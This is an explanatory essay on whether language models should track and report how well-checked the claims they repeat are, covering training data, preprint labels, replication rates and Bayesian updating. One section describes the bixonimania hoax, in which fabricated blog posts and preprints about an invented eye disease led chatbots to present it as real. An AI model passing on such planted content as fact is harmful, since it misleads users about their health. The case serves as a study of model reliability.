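# Should language models track and report the evidential status of the claims they repeat?

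## What evidential status is and how training text mixes it

The evidential status of a claim is how far people have checked it and by what means. A large language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and developers then adapt it to answer questions. That writing includes millions of scientific papers, among them unreviewed drafts, journal articles, repeat studies, and articles that journals later withdrew, along with press coverage of them. Models often repeat what they learned in one even tone, so a reader cannot tell whether a result comes from one small trial or many laboratories have reproduced it. Proposals for dealing with this differ over whether a model should track evidential status at all, and over what it should tell the reader.

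### One claim in five versions

In an invented example, a small team gives a herbal supplement to 20 adults over 60 and a placebo to 20 others. After eight weeks, everyone tries to recall a list of 30 words, and the supplement group remembers two more words on average. Five texts then appear online about the claim that this supplement improves memory.

| Text | What stands behind it | How it words the claim |
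|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 40 participants, no outside review | "The supplement may improve short-term word recall in healthy older adults. A larger trial is needed." |
| Abstract of the preprint, on its own | The same 40 participants, without the methods or limitations | "The supplement improved recall in older adults." |
| Journal article | The same 40 participants, after two outside experts read the manuscript | "In this small sample, people taking the supplement recalled slightly more words." |
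| Failed replication | 400 new participants, a different team | "We found no difference in recall between supplement and placebo." |
| News report | A press release about the journal article | "Daily capsule boosts memory, scientists show." |

A preprint is a paper made public before, or without, peer review. In peer review, a journal asks outside experts to read a manuscript and recommend changes, acceptance or rejection. Here the reviewers usefully got the authors to tone down a sentence, but they collected no data, so the journal article rests on the same 40 people as the preprint. A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether the finding holds. This one failed, and with ten times as many participants, it provides more evidence about the supplement than the other four texts combined.

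A hedge is a word or phrase that limits a writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "in this small sample". The preprint contains hedges, but its abstract omits them, as real abstracts sometimes do, and the news report has no caveats at all.

A retraction, which is a journal's or server's formal withdrawal of a paper, can also change the paper's status, but the reasons for retraction vary. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) used language models to sort 16,663 retraction notices and identified 1,540 papers, about 9%, that journals had retracted for fraud. The other notices concerned matters such as honest error, plagiarism, authorship disputes and publishers' mistakes, or gave too little information to classify. If the journal retracted the supplement article because one listed author had never agreed to appear on it, the 40 sets of test scores would be as informative as before.

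Preprint servers also hold withdrawn work. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) drew on a collection of papers withdrawn from arXiv, which holds more than 2.4 million papers in mathematics, physics, computer science and neighbouring fields. The largest category, withdrawals for critical errors, had 6,018 candidate cases. A language model screened the authors' comments on these cases and classified only 2,190 as clearly specifying the error, so even a reader who finds the withdrawal may not learn what was wrong.

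### Truth, support, wording and confidence

The question of whether the supplement improves memory in older adults has the same answer whichever of the five texts someone reads.

How well the claim is supported is a separate matter, and it changes as evidence comes in. Support was weak after the first trial and weaker after the replication. Evidential status is a partial record of that support. Its great advantage is that anyone can check whether a paper went through review or whether a second team tried to repeat the work. But "failed to replicate", for example, leaves out whether the second team ran its trial well.

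Wording can also be stronger or weaker than the evidence warrants. In the table, the news report has the weakest evidence but the strongest wording. Many scientists, on the other hand, hedge out of habit, even when writing about something that nobody in the field doubts.

The last of these is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the claim, either as a stated percentage or through the probabilities it assigns to words. A model can be very confident of a claim because the claim is true and well supported, or only because it sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested for this difference. It gave models a prompt containing examples of obviously true or false claims ("The Renaissance began in Japan"), then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that tracks plausibility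 does badly on this test. During training, models moved back and forth between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true, rather than steadily improving. The claim that a supplement improves memory sounds true, so a model's confidence in it may not be a good measure of the evidence.

### What next-token training does with the five versions

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes it as training a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a body of unstructured text.

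1. Software cuts each document into tokens and feeds the model a stretch of them.
2. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next.
3. The training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave "boosts" a probability of 0.02 after "Daily capsule", the loss at that position is about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.7.
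4. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, so that the loss on this text would be slightly lower. It repeats this over billions of positions.

All five texts about the supplement go through these steps in the same way. The preprint makes "may improve" a little more probable in contexts like its own, the news report does the same for "boosts", and the replication does the same for "no difference". The loss has no term for truth or peer review, and it doesn't require the model to store which document a claim came from along with the claim.

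That is weaker than saying the model cannot learn such things. Where the source of a text helps to predict its words, the loss falls if the model picks up on it, and source does help: journal articles and news reports differ in vocabulary, length and tone. So a model can learn to continue a news report in the manner of news and a methods section in the manner of a methods section. The trouble comes later, when someone types "Does this supplement improve memory?" The question resembles none of the five documents, and the answer draws on whatever all of them left in the weights. (Developers could also add labels to the training text that give each document's source, which would make the connection much easier to learn.)

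What they leave depends heavily on repetition. Reviewing earlier work, *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this the most widely corroborated result in the literature on memorisation: the more often a sample recurs in training, the more of it people can extract from the model afterwards. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put numbers on a related pattern. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. For 16 of the models, with sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the curve

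quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. At the steepest part of the curve, a literature ten times larger adds about 0.11 to the score, and a model ten times larger adds about 0.35. The two variables account for 60% of the variance. Small models also recalled mainly famous papers: the median citation count of the papers that Llama 3.1 8B got right was 2,419, against 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

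Citation counts and topic sizes measure attention, and a paper can attract attention by being wrong. Smith and colleagues say their evidence is correlational, since they could not see the training data and used the size of the literature as a proxy for it. Frequency also doesn't fully determine what models learn. *LMEnt* (2025) counted how often facts appeared during successive stretches of training and found that models forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

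A model may learn the claim better from the five versions than from five copies of one version. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises research showing that knowledge builds up through many small updates, which decay unless later text reinforces them, and that successful recall needs varied exposure to a fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on a single repeated sentence answered new questions about the fact less accurately than models trained on restatements, question-and-answer pairs and implications. A preprint, an abstract, an article and a news report are such restatements. The replication contradicts them, but it is one text among five, and a popular finding may have hundreds of retellings.

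Training may still favour the truth to a limited degree when documents disagree. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced those frequencies would put 50% of the probability on the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59.0% on it, and smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% at the four sizes tested. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Models did favour the correct solution over one false rule that was constructed differently. The models were tiny and the problems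 artificial, but the results suggest that training can partly cancel scattered mistakes, while an exaggeration that every news outlet copies from the same press release would be much harder to filter out.

### The mixture in an open corpus

The mix of text used to train commercial models is mostly unknown. Leading companies used to disclose a fair amount about their pretraining data but now disclose little. EleutherAI links this change partly to lawsuits in its announcement post, *The Common Pile v0.1*. The Common Pile is an open dataset of eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Kandpal and colleagues used it to train Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about one trillion tokens, and they published the mix.

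| Source | Documents after filtering | Passes in training | Tokens in the mix (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | 2,504,679 | 6 | 3.6 |
| arXiv papers | 304,048 | 6 | 29.3 |
| peS2o (papers from all fields) | 6,117,280 | 6 | 273.9 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 3,829,689 | 1 | 36.8 |
| News sites | 126,673 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 16,311,574 | 6 | 86.1 |
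| Other web pages | 6,852,137 | 6 | 87.1 |
| All 30 sources | 233,817,169 | | 999.3 |

These token counts are estimates from file size. The card for Common Pile's *Comma v0.1 dataset* lists 3.4 billion tokens for the abstracts and 35.8 billion for the arXiv papers, counted with Comma's tokenizer.

The four scholarly sources make up about 34% of the mix. Within the arXiv material, full papers contain eight times as many tokens as abstracts, although there are eight times as many abstracts as papers. Abstracts are more numerous because arXiv releases all of them for free use, whereas copyright limited Kandpal and colleagues to the full text of papers whose authors had chosen an open licence. For roughly seven in eight papers, the arXiv sources therefore supply only the abstract, and whether they include a paper's limitations section depends on the licence its authors chose when they uploaded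 it.

A trial of a memory supplement would most likely be in the biomedical part. That part includes PubMed Central, an archive run by the US National Library of Medicine, and much of peS2o, which has about 2.4 million papers in medicine and 1.5 million in biology, with some overlap. The training run went through peS2o six times and PubMed Central once. Kandpal and colleagues set these rates without considering peer review, largely by training a small model on each of the larger sources and testing it on general knowledge and commonsense benchmarks.

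Removing duplicates doesn't thin out the five versions either. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. About 25 scattered one-word edits to a 5,000-word paper are enough to bring the overlap below that threshold, so a preprint and the resulting article can easily both stay in the training data.

The format of peS2o illustrates how much of a paper's history survives in training text. Each document has six fields (Soldaini and Lo, 2023): the text, an identifier, the publication date (a best guess), the date the document entered the corpus, the corpus version, and a source field that marks it as either a full paper or a title with its abstract. No field records whether a paper was peer reviewed, replicated or retracted, though a developer could use the identifier to look some of this up. The processing also removes figures,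 tables and references, so the numbers behind a claim may be lost, as are the citations that would connect it to other work. In the second version of peS2o, titles with abstracts make up 79% of the training documents. The Common Pile uses a later version and keeps only the full papers.

PubMed Central records in the Common Pile keep the journal's name, but in a separate metadata field, and pretraining ordinarily uses only the text. News is a partial exception, because Kandpal and colleagues put the title and byline at the start of each article. They assembled the corpus in late 2024, so a paper that a journal retracted in 2025 is still there in its original form. If a later corpus includes the retraction notice, the notice will be one short document, separate from the article and from everything that repeats it.

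ArXiv papers make up 2.9% of Comma's mix but about 0.2% of the Dolma 3 pool. The Allen Institute for AI lists 21.4 billion tokens of arXiv papers in that pool, out of 9.31 trillion, though the pool also holds other scientific PDFs under a separate heading.

### Memory, lookup and three positions

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. With retrieval, a search system fetches documents when a question is asked and places them in the prompt. Retrieval can supply information the weights lack, such as last month's retraction notice or the line at the top of a page that identifies it as a preprint.

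The two sources of knowledge can conflict, and models do not always follow the retrieved document. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models prompts that contradicted a memorised fact, for example by moving a country's capital to another city. Models tended to give the memorised answer if they were larger or if the question was about a subject that occurs often in training data, though model families differed widely. The phrasing of the question also affected which answer they gave. A model could therefore repeat a common claim about a supplement even when the prompt includes the failed replication.

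Repetition within the prompt has a similar effect. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting statements from invented sources and found that the models tended to choose statements from government bodies and newspapers over those from private individuals and social media accounts. Repeating the less credible source's statement reversed this tendency.

There are three main positions on what a model should do about evidential status. The first is that the model should state it, telling the reader that the memory claim rests on a single trial with 40 participants and that a trial with 400 failed to reproduce the result. The second is that the reader mostly wants to know whether the supplement works, so the model should give a probability that the claim is true, and developers should aim for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how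 often such claims turn out true. The third is that status belongs in outside records that the model consults when someone asks, because status changes after training and models recall it poorly. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three offline models on 161 retracted articles, and in more than 80% of cases each model answered that the article had not been retracted.

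## The view that models should say where a claim comes from and how it was checked

The case for stating evidential status starts with the information a reader loses when a claim moves from a web page into a chatbot's answer. Anyone who opens the supplement preprint on a server sees a banner warning that it has not been peer reviewed. The journal article carries the journal's name, and the news report has a masthead. A chatbot's answer can omit all of these, leaving the reader to judge the claim by how the prose sounds. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a viewpoint article from August 2026, argues that readers then take clinical vocabulary as the sign that a medical claim is credible.

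People who hold this view mostly want the model to tell readers about a claim's weaknesses so that readers can decide for themselves how far to believe it. Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022) argue in *Caution, Preprint!* that readers who understand that a preprint is unreviewed take this into account, so nobody should withhold that information. They contrast this with bioRxiv's notice telling readers not to regard preprints as conclusive, which they find patronising.

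### An invented eye disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a condition called bixonimania. Its symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and pinkish eyelids, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a language model's answers. Her team put two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on the server Preprints.org. Both papers list as lead author Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates as "lying loser" and whose university does not exist.

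The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), is laid out like a randomised trial. Its methods section describes the recruitment of "fifty made-up individuals", and its funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery". It sorts participants into Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. The "blue light" has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. The plainest warnings are in the body of the paper, however, and a reader who knew nothing about skin types or wavelengths could easily take the abstract for real, since it reports a significant increase in pigmentation (p < 0.001). The server displayed an accurate banner throughout, which read "This version is not peer-reviewed."

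Chatbots began describing the disease as real almost at once. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot answered in April 2024 that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini called it "a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light", and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only the symptoms, the first suggestions were conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

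The first preprint went online on 26 April and the second on 6 May, so the April answers must have drawn mainly on the blog posts. The chatbots probably found those posts by searching the web, because a few weeks is very little time for a company to train and release a new model. The quoted answers are single examples, so they don't show how often each chatbot got it wrong.

In November 2024 the journal Cureus published a study of 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) wrote in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". They cited the second preprint under its joke title. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the mention in a peer-reviewed journal made models treat the condition as more real. This is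 plausible, but she doesn't compare models' answers from before and after publication.

The editor-in-chief of Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) explains that the editors lost confidence in the work because of three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The three authors disagreed with the decision. Nature reported the hoax on 7 April. On 10 April, Preprints.org withdrew the second paper for "fabricated and non-authentic content", according to the paper's page, now headed *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024). The second paper had been online for 23 months. Preprints.org also took down the first.

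Gemini's sentence did not report the evidential status of its claim. In April 2024, the literature on bixonimania consisted of two blog posts and, for the last few days of the month, one unreviewed paper. An answer such as "I can find this condition only in two blog posts" would have been accurate and required no medical knowledge.

A status label would not help a model that missed the jokes recognize an obvious fake. "Preprint, not peer reviewed" applies equally to *Bixonimania* and to thousands of sound papers. From November 2024 a label could even have made matters worse, because a model could truthfully have added that a peer-reviewed article describes the condition. In that article, Banchhor and colleagues examined patients with dark circles, and their one sentence on bixonimania rested entirely on the preprint. To avoid this problem, a model would have to give the status of the claim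 rather than of the document.

### What someone who passes on a report owes the listener

Most of what anyone knows about medicine comes from other people's word, or testimony. Philosophers have long disagreed about when a listener may rely on it. David Hume held that trust in a report must rest on experience of how reliable such reports are. Thomas Reid thought people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it.

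The argument for stating a claim's evidential status holds on either account. If Hume is right, a reader needs to know what kind of report a claim comes from, because small unreviewed trials and large replications have different track records. If Reid is right, a failed replication is the sort of reason for doubt that ends the default trust. A speaker who knows about the failure and doesn't mention it leaves the listener trusting a claim that the speaker has reason to question.

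The duty arises because asserting a claim means vouching for it. A listener who is told "this supplement improves memory" can fairly ask how the speaker knows. A speaker who says "a trial with 40 participants found that this supplement improves memory" vouches only for the existence of the trial and its result, and the listener can consult the trial with any further questions. Repeating the claim without mentioning the trial removes that option. A suspicious reader of the Cureus article could follow the reference to Preprints.org and find the made-up individuals within minutes, but a chatbot user who gets the same sentence without the reference can't.

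Doctors' advice complicates this argument. A cardiologist who tells a patient to take aspirin after a heart attack rarely names the trials, and few people would call that a breach of duty. But the cardiologist is trained to judge those trials, can usually produce the evidence on request, and may lose a licence for careless advice. This suggests that a speaker can meet the duty either by vouching for a claim and being able to back it up, or by giving its basis so that the listener can judge it. A model could take the first option if the claims it stated without their basis were reliable enough. The argument for disclosure is therefore strongest for claims where models are unreliable or the evidence is limited.

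Some philosophers would object that a model can't give testimony, since it has no intentions and nobody can hold it responsible. On that view, the duty moves to the developer and the chatbot is more like a measuring instrument, but someone who relies on an instrument still needs to know how far to trust its readings.

Some languages require speakers to mark the basis of a claim in the grammar, which linguists call evidentiality. The linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald estimates that about a quarter of the world's languages have some form of it. She described a detailed system in Tariana, a language of north-west Amazonia. A Tariana speaker who says that José played football has to choose among five verb endings. The choice depends on whether the speaker saw the game, heard it, inferred it from signs such as José's missing boots, assumed it from his habits, or learned of it from someone else. Leaving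 out the ending is a grammatical mistake, like leaving out the tense in English. Turkish has a simpler system, in which one past-tense ending covers both inference and hearsay.

Languages with grammatical evidentiality show that people can mark their sources in almost every sentence without tiring their listeners. But a verb ending adds only a syllable or two, while explaining peer review in English takes several lines. The grammatical categories are also too coarse for science. A model has never run a trial, so nearly every scientific claim it makes would take the "reported" ending, whether the claim came from a blog post or from ten replications. Readers need the model to distinguish reported claims by who made them and who has checked them since.

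### Whether readers use a preprint notice

This view assumes that readers can use the information. Wingen and colleagues tested that assumption in Germany and the United States. They described five findings from psychology and economics as coming from either preprints or peer-reviewed articles, and asked people without scientific training to rate each finding's credibility from 1 to 7.

| Participants | What readers learned about the preprints | Preprint rating | Reviewed article rating |
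|---|---|---|---|
| 204, Germany | The word "preprint" | 4.09 | 4.24 |
| 466, US | The word "preprint" | 4.58 | 4.73 |
| 113, Germany | A paragraph explaining preprints and peer review | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| 727, US, in four groups | That they are not peer reviewed | 4.42 | 4.65 |
| | A three-sentence explanation from the authors | 4.39 | 4.65 |
| | The same explanation from an outside source | 4.31 | 4.65 |

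The word "preprint" alone made no significant difference, but an explanation did. Unexpectedly, simply stating that the findings were not peer reviewed also made a difference. In the last experiment, credibility ratings did not differ significantly among the three preprint groups, although readers who got the explanation better understood how little quality control the findings had gone through. Readers of the short explanation learn that independent researchers usually assess a paper's quality and recommend for or against publishing it, and that this paper has not yet been through that process.

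An ordinary reader would probably react less than this, because the ratings come only from people who passed a check on whether they had understood the text. Wingen and colleagues recruited 1,051 people for the last experiment, and 739 passed. The materials also illustrate a weakness of peer review as a signal. All five findings really came from Nature or Science, but when the Social Sciences Replication Project repeated the experiments with new participants in 2018, it failed to reproduce two of them, one on poverty and attention and the other on analytical thinking and religious belief. For those two, a notice about replication would have been far more useful than one about peer review.

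Experiments with news articles have found weaker effects. *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain* (Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues, 2023) reports an April 2021 experiment in which 415 US adults read an article about whether side effects show that a COVID-19 vaccine is working. Briefly explaining that the study was a preprint had no effect on any outcome. Adding hedges, such as "may" and admissions of what the scientists did not know, lowered readers' trust in the scientists and their intention to get vaccinated, even though every version included the researchers' assurance that the vaccine works even in people who have no side effects. The effects were small, and intention dropped only among the 40% or so of readers who least liked hearing about uncertain science. This is some support for stating a claim's status precisely, since readers evidently extended their doubt about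 one claim to another that nobody in the article had questioned.

In *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025) later tested a fuller notice on 431 members of the US public and 837 students. It added that outside experts had not yet evaluated the study and no journal had published it. Both groups noticed it. The students rated the science as more uncertain with the notice (4.06 on a 7-point scale, against 3.67 without it), but the public did not. The notice did not directly change trust or the intention to get a booster shot in either group.

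Members of the public who were most aware of the notice tended to see the science as slightly less uncertain, possibly because they took the disclosure as a sign of honesty. Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues (2025), in *Using Preprint Sources in Science News*, likewise found no overall effect of a notice, but a gain in credibility among readers who noticed it. A model that discloses a weak source could therefore make some readers trust the claim more.

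Many readers don't know what "preprint" means. Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024), in *Public understanding of preprints*, collected 1,702 definitions of it and judged about 28% of the students' answers and 10% of the public's to be accurate. One person thought it meant "Easier for the reader to understand." A definition in the news article helped the students but not the public. *Preprints in times of COVID19* suggests replacing the word with "unrefereed manuscript" or "manuscript awaiting peer review", because "preprint" implies that a journal is about to print the paper. According to the University of Georgia, Ratcliff and Fleerackers advise journalists to explain peer review briefly and to warn that the findings may change.

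None of these experiments involved a chatbot, which can answer follow-up questions and adapt an explanation to the reader. But they suggest that a model should describe what has and hasn't been done, for example "one trial with 40 people, which no outside expert has reviewed", rather than just calling the study a "preprint".

### When a label changes what a reader does

Constant labels would tire readers, and a model that attached one to every sentence would be hard to tell from one that hedges everything. How serious this is depends on how often a label changes a decision. Suppose that acting on a claim brings a benefit B if the claim is true and a loss C if it is false. Acting is worthwhile when the probability p that the claim is true satisfies

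pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C).

A label matters when it moves the reader's probability across that threshold. In the supplement example, suppose that a reader gives the claim a probability of 70% after a flat statement, 40% after learning that it rests on one unreviewed trial with 40 participants, and 5% after learning that a trial with 400 found no effect. (All these numbers are invented.)

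| Decision | Threshold | After a flat statement | After "one small, unreviewed trial" | After "a larger trial found no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try one cheap bottle | 20% | Buys | Buys | Doesn't buy |
| Pay for a year's supply | 50% | Buys | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |
| Give up a prescribed drug for it | 95% | Keeps the drug | Keeps the drug | Keeps the drug |

The preprint label changes only the middle decision. News of the failed replication changes two, so if the model has room for only one fact, it should give that one. Neither label affects the last decision, because this reader wouldn't give up a prescribed drug on a 70% chance. A more trusting reader, who thought the flat statement was 97% likely to be true, would give up the drug, and either label could prevent serious harm to that reader.

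The same model can be used to weigh the value of labels against the fatigue they cause. Suppose a year's supply costs $300 and the benefit, if real, is worth $600 to the reader. If the probability that the benefit is real is 40%, buying the supply loses $60 on average (0.6 × $300 − 0.4 × $300), so a label that prevents the purchase is worth $60. If only one labelled claim in a thousand leads to such a decision, the average label is worth six cents, and the few seconds spent reading it could easily be worth more. Readers who find that nearly all labels are irrelevant will also start to skip them, including the useful one. If the language model labels only claims that someone seems about to act on, and one in 20 of those labels prevents a bad purchase, the average label is worth $3.

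A sensible policy would be for models to state a claim's evidential status when the evidence is weaker than a flat statement would suggest and the reader has something at stake, and otherwise to give it on request. A model would then label a claim about replacing a medicine without labelling one about how long a day lasts on Mercury. But readers who see warnings on some claims will tend to assume that the model has checked the rest, so a model that labels selectively and misses a retraction may mislead them more than one that never labels anything.

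## The view that models should say how likely a claim is to be true

People who hold this view think a model should weigh the trials of a supplement and give the reader the result, for example "there is about a 10% chance that this supplement improves memory". If the model only lists the trials and their review status, the reader has to work out whether the supplement improves memory, which is hard without some knowledge of statistics.

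Supporters of this view mainly argue that publication status is only a rough proxy for what the reader cares about. Two peer-reviewed articles can differ greatly in how likely their findings are to hold up. Much of this difference is visible in the number of participants, the size of the effect and the strength of the statistics. A model that can read these details but reports only that an article was peer reviewed omits most of the information it could have given. Weather services, by comparison, give the public a 70% chance of rain rather than a description of how their staff checked the instruments.

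### How often reviewed findings hold up

The largest recent test of reviewed findings is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 social and behavioural science journals between 2009 and 2018.

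*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 of these claims, all positive results, from 164 papers. The teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated by the most common criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Some papers contributed several claims, and when Tyner and colleagues gave every paper equal weight, the rate was 49.3%. The median effect size also fell, from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The teams could attempt only the replications that were feasible, so the rate for the whole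 literature may be somewhat different.

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of replication success, with rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from testing the original and new data together, which makes success easier because the original positive result counts towards it. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. Many findings failed that test because their effects were real but much smaller than first reported.

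All of these papers had passed peer review, so in these fields a finding labelled "peer reviewed" can have a roughly even chance of holding up. The label also doesn't help readers tell which findings will hold up.

The p-value in the paper gives some help. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates the chance that a significant finding would be significant again, in the same direction, if someone repeated the study with the same number of participants.

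They estimated how large true effects tend to be in each field, correcting for journals' preference for significant results. For a true effect z, measured in standard errors, the chance of a successful repeat is about 1 − Φ(1.96 − z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then averaged this chance over all the true effects that could have produced the observed p-value. If every study with p = 0.05 had estimated its effect exactly right, z would be 1.96 and the chance would be 50%. The averages are much lower because a study that only just reaches significance has usually overestimated the true effect by chance.

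| Field | Chance of replication at p = 0.05 | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.005 | p-value needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 25% | 40% | 46% | 0.00006 |
| Psychology | 22% | 37% | 44% | 0.00005 |
| Experimental social science | 10% | 23% | 33% | 0.0001 |

One psychology article could therefore have a 22% chance of replicating and another in the same journal an 80% chance, and a model that gave only their status would describe them identically. Results are more likely to replicate in fields with larger samples. Using a large collection of economics papers, Vu and Faridani estimate that a result with p = 0.05 has a 34% chance of replicating if it comes from a randomised trial, and a 43% to 50% chance if it comes from a study that uses observational data to imitate an experiment.

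They also checked their method against 70 findings that other teams had tried to replicate, and compared it with prediction markets in which academics had bet on the same replications. The formula did about as well as the markets, with an average squared error of 0.216 compared with 0.220 (lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25). It used only the test statistics, the typical size of effects in the field and the replicators' rules for choosing sample sizes.

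### What peer review changes

The word "preprint" is a more important warning the more often review overturns papers' conclusions. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared life-science preprints from the first months of COVID-19 with their journal versions. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of papers on other subjects, and most of these changes did not alter the paper's main message. The comparison covered only preprints that a journal later published. Preprints that no journal accepted may well be worse, and a reader can't know whether a new preprint will be accepted.

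Peer review also leaves a good deal unchecked. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind published articles from five economics journals, using the data and code that the articles' authors had released. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, out of 4,452 sets of files. A discrepancy need not affect an article's conclusion, but the exercise illustrates what proponents of this view want, since the model examined the evidence itself instead of relying on the journal's decision to publish.

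### The supplement by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule makes it possible to compare what different pieces of news are worth. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the news if the claim is true ÷ chance of the news if it is false)

Suppose that after the trial with 40 participants, a reader gives the supplement even odds of improving memory. A second team then runs a replication that has a 90% chance of a significant result if the supplement works (90% power) and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A significant result multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which raises the probability from 50% to about 95%. A nonsignificant result multiplies the odds by 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 10%.

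A trial with 400 participants could plausibly have that much power. If recall scores have a standard deviation of three words, such a trial has 90% power to detect a true gain of about one word, half of what the first trial reported. With the same standard deviation, the first trial's p-value would be about 0.04. Vu and Faridani estimate that just-significant findings like this in psychology have little more than a one in five chance of succeeding again in a trial of the same size.

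| What the reader learns | Chance of this if the supplement works | Chance if it doesn't | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A replication with 90% power succeeded | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| A replication with 90% power failed | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| A replication with 25% power succeeded | 25% | 5% | 83% |
| A replication with 25% power failed | 75% | 95% | 44% |

Both failures in the table have the status "failed to replicate", but one is nearly conclusive and the other should hardly change the reader's mind. Vu and Faridani find a similar pattern in experimental economics when they calculate the probability that an effect is close to zero. For a finding with p = 0.05, this probability starts at 16%. A successful replication of the same size lowers it to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%.

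A preprint label should lower a reader's confidence much less than a high-powered failed replication does. Suppose reviewed findings of this kind hold up 50% of the time and preprints 47% (both numbers are invented). A reader who assumed the supplement trial was peer reviewed, then learns it wasn't, should move from 50% to 47%. If the two rates are equal, the reader shouldn't move at all. In the earlier example, a reader dropped from 70% to 40% on learning that the claim rested on one small, unreviewed trial. Nearly all of that drop would have to come from the trial having only 40 participants. The readers Wingen and colleagues tested marked preprints down by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, which may be about right.

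The shift is small only if preprints replicate about as often as reviewed papers, and whether they do probably varies by field. It would be a poor assumption for a server full of rejected manuscripts, or for bixonimania.

### A theorem without referees

A claim can also have stronger support than its status suggests. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Roughly, the question is whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller space inside it back into itself. The paper constructs a transformation that doesn't, so the answer is no. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported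 in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

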